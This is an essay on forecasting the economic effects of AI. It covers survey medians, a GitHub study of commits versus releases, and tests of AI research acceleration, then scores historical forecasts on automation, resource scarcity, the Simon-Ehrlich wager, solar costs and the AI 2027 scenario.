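*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* reports that the median respondent in every group surveyed expected substantial advances in AI by 2030 and US GDP growth of 2.5% a year. Government agencies and private forecasters typically expect about 2.0% over the medium run and 1.7% over the long run.

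An extra half a percentage point of growth a year adds about 5% to output in ten years. If respondents attribute all of it to AI, they expect roughly four or five times the gain that Acemoglu does. This is still far from explosive growth. But forecasters with similar medians can disagree widely about unlikely outcomes. A respondent with the 90/10 beliefs described above would give a median forecast of 2%, below the survey's figure, while believing the economy had a one-in-ten chance of growing more than two-hundredfold in 30 years.

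The survey also asked for conditional forecasts, and the experts expected substantial economic effects in its "rapid" scenario, where AI surpasses people at many cognitive and physical tasks. According to Semafor's *Expert survey sees higher GDP growth, job losses from AI* (2026), the fastest scenarios could bring growth "not seen since World War II" and reduce the share of people in the labour force.

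These answers make sense if respondents think in terms of weak links, because a scenario in which AI outperforms people at "many" tasks still leaves other tasks for people to do. Hanson's growth eras and the research feedback model would suggest a wider range, including much faster growth. The conditional answers are more useful than the 2.5% for finding out why people disagree. Two people who give the same growth forecast for the rapid scenario may still disagree about how likely that scenario is, and an argument about economics would not resolve that disagreement.

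Executives expect less from AI than its developers do, but more than Acemoglu does. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of over 5,000 executives. Nine out of ten reported that AI had not affected their company's productivity or employment in the past three years. The executives expected on average that it would raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years, more than Acemoglu forecast for the whole economy over ten years. Executives can see their own costs but may share the general enthusiasm for AI, and even so their average expectation is small.

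Forecasters differ more on questions about AI research itself. In a 2025 study by METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, the median expert gave a 20% chance that the growth of effective computing would triple by 2029, and the median superforecaster gave 8%. Effective computing combines the amount of hardware with the efficiency of the software. In May 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, gave a 60% chance that an AI system could build its own successor by the end of 2028. The two forecasts concern different events, and neither concerns GDP. Someone could accept Clark's estimate and still expect ordinary economic growth for years, if other tasks still limited output.

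### Code and releases

Software is a good place to look for bottlenecks, because programmers adopted AI early and online records show each stage of their work. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier and compared what the two did next.

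The first tools suggested code as the developer typed. Later ones edited code alongside the developer, and the most recent ones work alone on a task the developer assigns. The table shows the combined effect of adopting them.

| Stage of production | Increase |
|---|---|
| Commits (saved changes to the code) | 180% |
| Projects worked on | 50% |
| Releases (finished versions for users) | 30% |

Demirer and colleagues think human work limits the later stages, since people still review changes and decide what to release. Their results fit an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the AI's output and human effort, close to the 0.2 that reproduces Jones's illustration and well below the 0.5 of the harmonic mean.

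Developers launched many more new apps on two of the four app marketplaces studied, Apple's App Store and the Chrome Web Store, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise on any of the four. This could be because the extra apps are poor or because customers need time to find them, and the data fit both explanations.

The choice of stage also changes the result of Acemoglu's calculation. If developers worked the same hours and all their commits were equally valuable, a 180% increase in commits would mean each took 64% less labour. By the same reasoning, a 30% increase in releases would mean each took 23% less. Replacing the 27% in his formula with 64% raises the productivity gain to 1.6%, while using 23% lowers it to 0.57%. If the forecaster counts finished products, Acemoglu's estimate of the labour saving therefore still looks reasonable after years of better coding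 tools, since 23% is close to 27%.

This doesn't support his estimate of how much work AI will affect, which matters more over several decades. The study also covers little of the software that companies write for their own use, and it cannot measure quality directly. AI may also lead developers to commit smaller changes more often, in which case part of the drop between commits and releases comes from how people count code rather than from a bottleneck. The flat use of new apps is harder to explain that way, and it supports the view that writing code faster has so far added much less to what consumers get than to the amount of code written.

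### Is AI research feeding on itself?

Cunningham and colleagues tested whether AI already improves itself enough to keep accelerating without more people or computing power. They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. They estimate that progress would keep accelerating on its own if a one-point rise in the index made AI research at least 15% more productive.

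One estimate of the actual effect uses a survey in which Anthropic's engineers said that AI made them four times as productive. The company's models had gained 16 points since early 2025, when studies had found no clear benefit. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, since 1.09¹⁶ is roughly 4. A rate of 15% per point would have required a gain of more than ninefold.

The 15% threshold is the point at which research effort rises as fast as software efficiency, which is the borderline in the research feedback model if λ equals β. At 9%, research effort rises only about 0.6% for each 1% improvement in efficiency, so progress would slow if the number of people and the amount of computing stopped growing.

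The authors think the engineers overestimated their gains, which would put the true figure below 9%. But 9% is an average over more than a year, and they expect the effect to have grown as models improved, so it may be higher for the latest models. The threshold is also uncertain. If efficiency has grown tenfold a year instead of threefold, and research effort grew as they assume, the threshold falls to about 7%, and the 9% estimate exceeds it. But OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing used for AI coding grew 100-fold in six months. If research effort has grown faster than they assumed, each unit of effort has achieved less, and the threshold is higher.

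The calculation is therefore weak evidence against a self-sustaining acceleration at present, and the paper does not rule one out in the near future. The calculation also tests only the direct loop from better AI to better AI software. AI companies can use rising revenue to buy more computers, which speeds up progress even if the software loop is weak.

Current evidence fits the bottleneck model best, at least for finished software. Growth slightly above the recent trend is a reasonable default for the next five years. The same evidence is a much weaker guide to growth through 2060, because the high-growth forecasts depend on AI taking over the tasks that now hold output back. A forecaster could watch whether releases start to catch up with commits, and whether each one-point rise in the Epoch Capabilities Index adds more than 15% to research productivity. GDP would be a late signal, since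 AI research could accelerate for some time before the rest of the economy did.

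## What past technological forecasts show

Nobody can check a forecast of growth to 2060 yet, but many older forecasts have reached their target dates. The most useful are those in which economists and their critics addressed the same question from different default assumptions, as they did for jobs in the 1960s, natural resources in the 1970s and, more recently, the cost of solar power.

### Automation and jobs

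The Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution (1964), a group of academics and activists, warned President Johnson that computers and self-regulating machines had begun a new era of production. The committee expected output per hour to rise faster from then on, private employers to create no significant number of jobs in the coming years, and a permanent jobless class to form. It asked the government to guarantee everyone an income.

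The committee based this on recent figures. Unemployment had stayed at or above 5.5% in the 1960s, while output per hour had grown by more than 3.5% a year from 1961 to 1963. The committee credited private industry's own efforts with only about 200,000 of the 4.3 million jobs created between 1957 and 1962. It complained that conventional economists denied or ignored the problem because they believed more spending would put people back to work.

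Congress set up the National Commission on Technology, Automation, and Economic Progress that August. Its fourteen members included union leaders, company heads and the sociologist Daniel Bell. The New York Review of Books pointed out that only two were economists, one of them the growth theorist Robert Solow. Even so, the commission's report, *Technology and the American Economy* (1966), made the conventional economic argument that weak demand was to blame for high unemployment.

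The reasoning starts from an accounting relation. If each worker produces more every year and more people look for work, output has to grow fast enough to employ them all. Shorter working hours reduce the growth needed. With the commission's figures for the following years, unemployment would stay constant if output grew by about

2.8% (output per hour) + 1.9% (labour force) − 0.4% (hours) = 4.3% a year.

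Output grew by only 2.4% a year from 1953 to 1960. The labour force was growing more slowly then, and the commission calculated that another 0.4 percentage points of growth would have stopped unemployment from rising. Machines had eliminated particular jobs, but by the commission's account people could not find others because customers were buying too little.

A tax cut in 1964 tested whether machines or weak spending had caused unemployment among less-educated workers. These workers gained most from the extra spending, which should have done little for them if machines had made them unemployable.

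| Schooling | Unemployment before | Unemployment after, 1965 |
|---|---|---|
| Eight years or less | 7.6% | 5.9% |
| High school only | 4.8% | 4.1% |
| College degree | 1.5% | 1.4% |

Overall unemployment was 3.8% when the commission reported in February 1966 (Conversable Economist, 2014). Private employers added nearly ten million jobs between 1964 and 1969.

The committee was also wrong about productivity. Output per hour in the American private economy grew by 2.9% a year from 1948 to 1973 and by only 0.9% from 1973 to 1989 (Nordhaus 1992, *Lethal Model 2*). The committee had extrapolated from three years of recovery after a recession, when output per hour usually rises quickly. The commission used the trend since 1947 and expected little change over the next decade. Its forecast was about right until 1973, but the commission did not foresee the slowdown.

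The commission forecast that 88.7 million people would be in work in 1975, assuming 3% unemployment. About 86 million had jobs that year, during a recession in which unemployment averaged 8.5%. The forecast was only 3% too high because two errors partly cancelled out. More people wanted work than the commission expected, and a smaller share of them found it.

The commission was right mostly because it relied on economic theory, which identified weak demand as the cause of unemployment, and on a long historical regularity, which supplied the productivity figure. It also had some luck, because spending on the Vietnam War was lowering unemployment as the members wrote, which they acknowledged. They also protected themselves by saying that public policy would be to blame for any future rise in unemployment, so the 8.5% rate of 1975 would not count against them. The results by schooling are better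 evidence for their view, because those figures could have contradicted it.

The commission declined to look more than ten years ahead, and it had good reason to think it could manage ten. A study of 20 major innovations found that after the Second World War, an average of 14 years passed between a technical discovery and its first commercial use. The commission allowed perhaps another five years for a large effect on the economy. Any technology that would matter by 1976 was therefore probably already on its way to market. This method fails for a forecast fifty years ahead because many of the relevant discoveries have not happened yet.

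### Running out of resources

In 1972 a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology published the best-known forecast of scarcity, the Club of Rome's *The Limits to Growth*. The team used a computer model of population, food, industry, resources and pollution, and concluded that growth probably could not continue much beyond 2100.

One of the team's calculations shows why fixed reserves looked so alarming. Suppose that known reserves would last *s* years at today's rate of use, but use grows at a rate *r*. Total use after *t* years, measured in years of today's use, is (eʳᵗ − 1)/*r*. The reserves run out when this equals *s*, so

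*t* = ln(*rs* + 1)/*r*.

Chromium reserves would have lasted 420 years at constant use. With growth of 2.6% a year, they would last only 95. Even finding five times as much chromium would extend this only to 154 years. *The Limits to Growth* gives these results for other materials:

| Resource | Years at constant use | Years with growing use | Years with growing use and five times the reserves |
|---|---|---|---|
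| Copper | 36 | 21 | 48 |
| Oil | 31 | 20 | 50 |
| Silver | 16 | 13 | 42 |
| Zinc | 23 | 18 | 50 |

The projection assumed that oil use would grow by 3.9% a year. Starting from 1970, known reserves would then have run out in 1990, or in 2020 if they had been five times as large. Oil did not run out by either date. Its use roughly doubled over those fifty years, whereas the assumed growth would have multiplied it by seven. Companies also kept finding oil and learning to extract more of it, so known reserves rose from 455 billion barrels to about 1.7 trillion, even though people burned more than a trillion barrels over that period.

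The MIT team predicted that most important non-renewable resources would be extremely costly in a hundred years if demand kept growing, which is a prediction for the 2070s. Critics have often unfairly treated this table as the book's forecast. The team called such an index too simple and built a model in which rising prices encourage substitution and better mining. In that model, chromium lasts 125 years.

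Other forecasts from the same school are easier to check. *World Dynamics*, a 1971 book by the MIT engineer Jay Forrester, laid the groundwork for the model. The economist William Nordhaus, quoted in MacroBusiness' *Dr Keen* (2020), complained that Forrester had predicted in the book that the world's material living standards would peak in 1990, without using economic theory or data. Average income kept rising after 1990, so Nordhaus was right to doubt the forecast. MacroBusiness quotes him to accuse him of basing his later work on climate change on poor data, and being right about Forrester's forecast does not answer that charge.

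The MIT authors updated their work in 1992. Nordhaus reports that their baseline scenario had food production per person peaking in 1994 and falling by 40% over the next three decades, and industrial output per person peaking around 2010 and then falling by about 4% a year. Food production per person rose instead, and industrial output has not followed the predicted decline. Resilience, a website sympathetic to the original book, stresses that the book contained 12 scenarios and that the "standard run" assumed no change of policy. But governments did not adopt the programme that the authors thought necessary to prevent a collapse, so the assumption of unchanged policy does little to explain why the 1992 baseline was wrong.

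Nordhaus showed that the gloomy result did not need a complicated model. He assumed that labour accounts for 60% of the value of production, capital for 20%, land for 10% and natural resources for 10%. Population grows at a rate *n*, people use up a share *μ* of the remaining resources each year, and technology improves at a rate *h*. If capital grows in step with output, income per person grows at

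*g* = (*h* − 0.2*n* − 0.1*μ*)/0.8.

With population growing by 1% a year and resource stocks shrinking by 0.5%, technology has to improve by only 0.25% a year to prevent decline.

| Yearly improvement in technology | Yearly growth in income per person | Income after 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | −0.3% | 0.7 times |
| 0.25% | 0% | the same |
| 1% | 0.9% | 2.5 times |
| 2% | 2.2% | 8.7 times |

The MIT model assumed no continuing technical progress. Nordhaus put the historical rate of progress in rich countries at 1% to 2% a year. Including progress at that rate changes the forecast from decline to growth. His formula also assumes that people can replace scarce resources fairly easily with labour and capital. If some resource is essential and technology does not reduce the amount needed, output eventually shrinks as fast as the supply of that resource.

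Economists could not refute the forecast with theory alone, because a market can signal that something is scarce, but the signal does not create more of it. Nordhaus acknowledged this, calling the dispute "ultimately an empirical matter". His side did better because it relied on the long record of technical progress, a historical regularity that the MIT authors had left out.

Prices mostly supported him. Relative to wages, the prices of oil and coal fell by a factor of 5 to 6.5 from 1880 to 1970. The prices of four major minerals fell by 1.6% to 2.4% a year over the century. But most of these declines stopped after 1970, and the price of standing timber had risen by 1.5% a year since 1910. Resources also look more plentiful when their prices are compared with wages than with other prices. If a metal's price stays the same after inflation while real wages double, its price halves on Nordhaus's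 measure.

*Update to Limits to Growth* (Branderhorst, 2020) compared the *Limits to Growth* model with recent data. Such comparisons give weak support to a forecast of collapse while the economy is still growing, because the collapse scenario also begins with growth and only its predicted turning point distinguishes it from an ordinary growth forecast.

Nordhaus's own long-range forecast cannot be checked yet either. He estimated that limited resources, limited land and pollution would make world output in 2050 nearly a fifth lower than it would be without these constraints. That means about 0.3 percentage points less growth a year from 1980, a substantial loss but far from a collapse.

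### The Simon and Ehrlich wager

In 1980 the economist Julian Simon offered to bet that resources would get cheaper. The biologist Paul Ehrlich accepted, and with two colleagues chose chromium, copper, nickel, tin and tungsten. They bought $200 worth of each on paper. If the total value rose faster than inflation over ten years, Simon would pay the difference. Otherwise, Ehrlich's side would pay him.

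Simon won his bet with Ehrlich on all five metals. *Update on the Five Metals from the Simon–Ehrlich Bet*, published by Human Progress, a site that promotes Simon's ideas, gives the average price fall as 36% after inflation and Ehrlich's payment as $576.07. The two figures are consistent, because 36% of $1,000 is $360 in 1980 dollars, or about $576 after the decade's rise of nearly 60% in consumer prices.

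In *Luck or Skill*, Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski (2009) calculated who would have won the bet with the same metals for every possible starting year from 1900.

| | Ten-year bets | 25-year bets |
|---|---|---|
| Number of bets | 98 | 83 |
| Share won by Ehrlich | 61.2% | 59.0% |
| Ehrlich's average return | 10.5% | 13.8% |

The decade Simon and Ehrlich chose for their bet was among the 15 worst for Ehrlich. Kiel and colleagues conclude that Simon was lucky and that nobody should use the bet to argue against environmental regulation.

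McClintick and Emmett examined the bet between Simon and Ehrlich over ten separate decades. Simon, who bet that prices would fall, would have won five of those bets by large margins, as well as a single bet on the whole century. Ehrlich can win most of the ten-year bets even when prices fall over the century. If prices rise by 40% in six decades and fall by 50% in the other four, Ehrlich wins six bets and gains 4% on average, but prices end the century at 47% of their starting level.

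The 98 bets contain much less information than their number suggests, because they overlap. Bets that start in 1950 and 1951 share nine of their ten years, and the period from 1900 to 2007 has room for only ten separate decades. Six wins in ten could easily be chance. The study is still good evidence that Simon's victory depended on the date, but it gives little reason to expect that Ehrlich would usually win in future.

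The choice of metals mattered less in the 1980s. Kirchner, in *The Simon-Ehrlich wager over 124 years*, finds that Simon would also have won with an index of 42 commodities, and that the result was similar in the 1990s. Emmett and Grabowski, in *Better lucky than good*, analyse the bet as a short sale, in which an investor profits if an asset's price falls. Simon could win at most the value of the metals, but his possible loss had no limit. He also let Ehrlich choose the number of metals. A small basket was risky for Simon because a strike or a new use could raise the price of one metal even if resources in general were getting cheaper.

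In 1995 Ehrlich and the climate scientist Stephen Schneider proposed a second bet on a list of trends, including global temperature and atmospheric carbon dioxide, but Simon refused. Desrochers, Geloso and Szurmak, in *Care to Wager Again*, find that Ehrlich and Schneider would have come out ahead in the first decade on the measurable trends. Metals can get cheaper while the climate warms, so neither bet could settle the wider argument about growth and the environment.

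Economic theory gave Simon less support than people often assume. High prices encourage mining, recycling and substitution, but not necessarily within ten years. Harold Hotelling's 1931 theory of exhaustible resources, now a standard one, even gives a reason for prices to rise. A mine owner can sell the ore now or leave it in the ground as an investment. For both choices to be worthwhile, the profit on each tonne must grow at the interest rate.

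Cheaper extraction can hide this effect for decades. Suppose a tonne sells for $100, of which $90 covers mining costs and $10 is profit. If the costs fall by 2% a year and the profit rises by 4% a year, the price drops to $82 after 20 years but rises to $104 after 50. Simon's broader optimism therefore relied on the historical pattern of improving technology, and he won this bet partly through luck.

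### The falling cost of solar power

Economists and engineers use large models of energy and the economy to estimate the cost of cutting carbon emissions. In *Empirically Grounded Technology Forecasts and the Energy Transition*, Way, Ives and colleagues (2022) collected 2,905 projections from such models of how fast solar power would get cheaper between 2010 and 2020. The projected declines averaged 2.6% a year and none reached 6%, but the actual decline was 15% a year.

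Over ten years, a cost that falls by 2.6% a year drops by 23%. At 6% a year it drops by 46%, and at 15% a year by 80%.

Many of the models included a minimum cost for solar power or a limit on how quickly companies could install it. Modellers added these restrictions, which don't follow from economic theory, because they thought rapid progress could not last. The restrictions then prevented the models from showing continued rapid progress.

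Someone who extended past trends would have done better. One such rule, often called Moore's law after the version for computer chips, assumes that cost falls by a constant percentage each year. Another, Wright's law, assumes that it falls by a constant percentage each time total production doubles. In symbols, if *x* is everything produced so far,

cost = *a* × *x*⁻ᵇ,

and each doubling of *x* multiplies the cost by 2⁻ᵇ. A common estimate for solar panels is a 20% fall per doubling. The world's solar capacity grew from about 40 gigawatts in 2010 to about 710 in 2020, which is a little over four doublings. Wright's law then gives a fall of about 60%. That is still too small, but much closer to 80% than the models' average of 23%.

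This comparison gives Wright's law an unfair advantage, because a forecaster in 2010 did not know how much solar power people would install. Meng, Way and colleagues (2021) ran a fairer test in *Comparing Expert Elicitation and Model-Based Probabilistic Technology Cost Forecasts for the Energy Transition*. They studied six energy technologies whose future costs experts had previously estimated. They extrapolated each technology's costs to 2019 with both Moore's law and Wright's law, using only the data available at various past dates.

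The extrapolated ranges contained the actual cost much more often than the experts' ranges did, and the extrapolated central estimates were closer to it. Both approaches still underestimated progress for almost every technology. Government policy and changes in the market may have sped up progress across the whole energy sector, which neither approach captured.

Here the best forecast came from a historical regularity that no theory guarantees, and that regularity does not hold for every source of energy. The cost of building nuclear plants rose in several countries as engineers gained experience. Solar panels, by contrast, are small, identical products that factories make by the million, so manufacturers can try improvements quickly. Meng and colleagues similarly found that extrapolation predicts lower future costs than experts do for more modular technologies, and higher costs for less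 modular ones.

### Scoring whole lists of predictions

Researchers have also scored large sets of forecasts, which avoids relying on a few famous disputes. In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, listed 100 technical innovations they considered very likely by the end of the century. For *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (2002), Richard Albright had a panel judge these predictions. The panel counted a prediction as a success if it was good and came true in time.

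Fewer than half of the developments that Kahn and Wiener called "very likely" came about. If they meant at least an 80% chance, they were far too confident. A forecaster who gives every item 80% and is right half the time gets an average Brier score of 0.68, worse than the 0.5 for answering 50% every time.

The 1967 predictions about computers and communications did much better, with a success rate of about 80%. Albright attributes this to steady exponential improvement in components such as chips and data storage. Forecasters could already see that trend and ask what cheaper computing would make possible. They had no comparable trend for most other subjects on the list.

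In *An Examination of Factors Affecting Accuracy in Technology Forecasts*, Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013) tested whether nine features of forecasts affected their accuracy. They checked whether each predicted event had happened and how close its date was to the forecast. Only the forecasting method and the time horizon had a statistically significant effect. Forecasts with shorter horizons were more accurate, and quantitative methods were more accurate than qualitative ones.

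Experts were the best at predicting whether something would happen, while quantitative methods were better at predicting when. This suggests that a forecaster could ask specialists which technologies are feasible and use past trends to estimate the dates. Predicted dates were as likely to be too late as too early, so the study gives no reason to shift every date in one direction.

In *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (2018), Alexander Kott and Philip Perconti asked experts to rate the accuracy of several authors' forecasts, made in the 1990s, of military weapons and equipment by 2020. The ratings were quite high overall. Forecasts about gathering and processing information were significantly more accurate than forecasts about physical effects, such as those of new weapons. This matches Albright's result, though both probably reflect the same long improvement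 in computing.

Muehlhauser returned to the subject in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019), a review of forecasts made at least ten years ahead. He concluded that little can be learned from existing studies about how well people make such forecasts. Most of the original predictions were too vague to score reliably, and few came with probabilities. Researchers also seldom compared the forecasts with a simple alternative, so a high score may only show that the questions were easy. For example, almost anyone in 1990 could have correctly predicted that computers would be faster in 2020.

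The software engineer Dan Luu (2022) was harsher in *Futurist Prediction Methods and Accuracy*, which checks the published predictions of well-known futurists. He found that most had very poor records and gave the inventor Ray Kurzweil a success rate of about 7%. Kurzweil had reviewed 147 of his own predictions for 2009 and counted 86% as correct. The two men scored different lists, but much of the gap comes from how generously each reads a prediction. Luu thinks the people with better records knew their subjects in detail and learned from their mistakes, while many futurists applied one favourite idea to everything. Tetlock found a similar pattern when he compared foxes and hedgehogs.

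None of these studies sorts forecasts by whether they started from conventional economics, contrarian views or theory not based on past patterns. Fye and colleagues come closest among the studies of long lists of forecasts, because many of the quantitative methods they examine extend past patterns. Meng and colleagues compare expert opinion with trends more directly, but only for energy costs.

### Early scores for AI forecasts

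Forecasts about AI can be checked sooner. Both superforecasters and specialists underestimated AI's benchmark results in the 2022 tournament. Based on recent benchmark scores, the Forecasting Research Institute again found in 2026 that its median expert was probably underestimating progress substantially.

*AI 2027*, by contrast, overestimated the pace of early progress. The scenario, published in April 2025 by a small research group called the AI Futures Project, describes AI systems that speed up AI research and become far more capable than people within a few years. When the group later graded its early predictions, it found that progress had been slower than the scenario predicted.

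The two results are compatible, since progress can be faster than the median expert expects and slower than a dramatic scenario. They also concern different kinds of forecast. A median is a central estimate, while a scenario describes one possible sequence of events in detail, and its writers may think another sequence is more likely.

A scenario can also be late without being very wrong. Suppose AI advances at two-thirds of the pace in *AI 2027*. A milestone the scenario places at the end of 2027, 32 months after publication, would arrive after 48 months, in the spring of 2029. A forecast of 2050 for the same milestone would still be off by much more. But the early grades cannot show whether the later milestones will happen, and they cover little of the economic change that most long-range forecasters care about.

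### Missing and repeated cases

People remember forecasts that failed spectacularly or succeeded against the odds. The wager between Simon and Ehrlich over metal prices became famous after Simon won easily. If the prices had barely moved, few textbooks would mention it. A history assembled from such stories exaggerates how often forecasters are badly wrong and how often a lone dissenter is right. Denrell and Fang found the bias toward lone dissenters in economic forecasts.

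Technology cost data have a similar gap, because products that stayed expensive often disappeared before anyone could collect many years of data. The long cost records mostly cover products that people kept buying, so a forecaster who learns from them may expect a new technology to get cheaper faster than it will.

Some forecasts are too vague to refute. The Ad Hoc Committee's prediction that private employers would stop creating jobs was clear enough to test, and it proved wrong. Its larger claim, that machines would come to produce almost everything with little human help, had no date, so supporters can say in any decade that it is still on its way. If it eventually comes true, it deserves credit only if supporters can show that the committee's reasoning explains why.

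There are also few independent cases. Many successful forecasts about computers relied on the same improvement in chips, so they are closer to one success than to dozens. If 25 forecasts have errors with a correlation of 0.5, they provide about as much information as two independent forecasts, according to the formula used earlier for groups of forecasters. The same oil shocks and recessions affected the resource forecasts, and the same Chinese factories and European subsidies affected the solar projections.

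The failed warnings of 1964 reveal little about wages in an economy where machines could do all human work, because no such economy has existed. The record of solar panels and computer chips is more useful because it shows how far costs can fall as production grows. A forecaster can use it to estimate when machine workers might become cheap.
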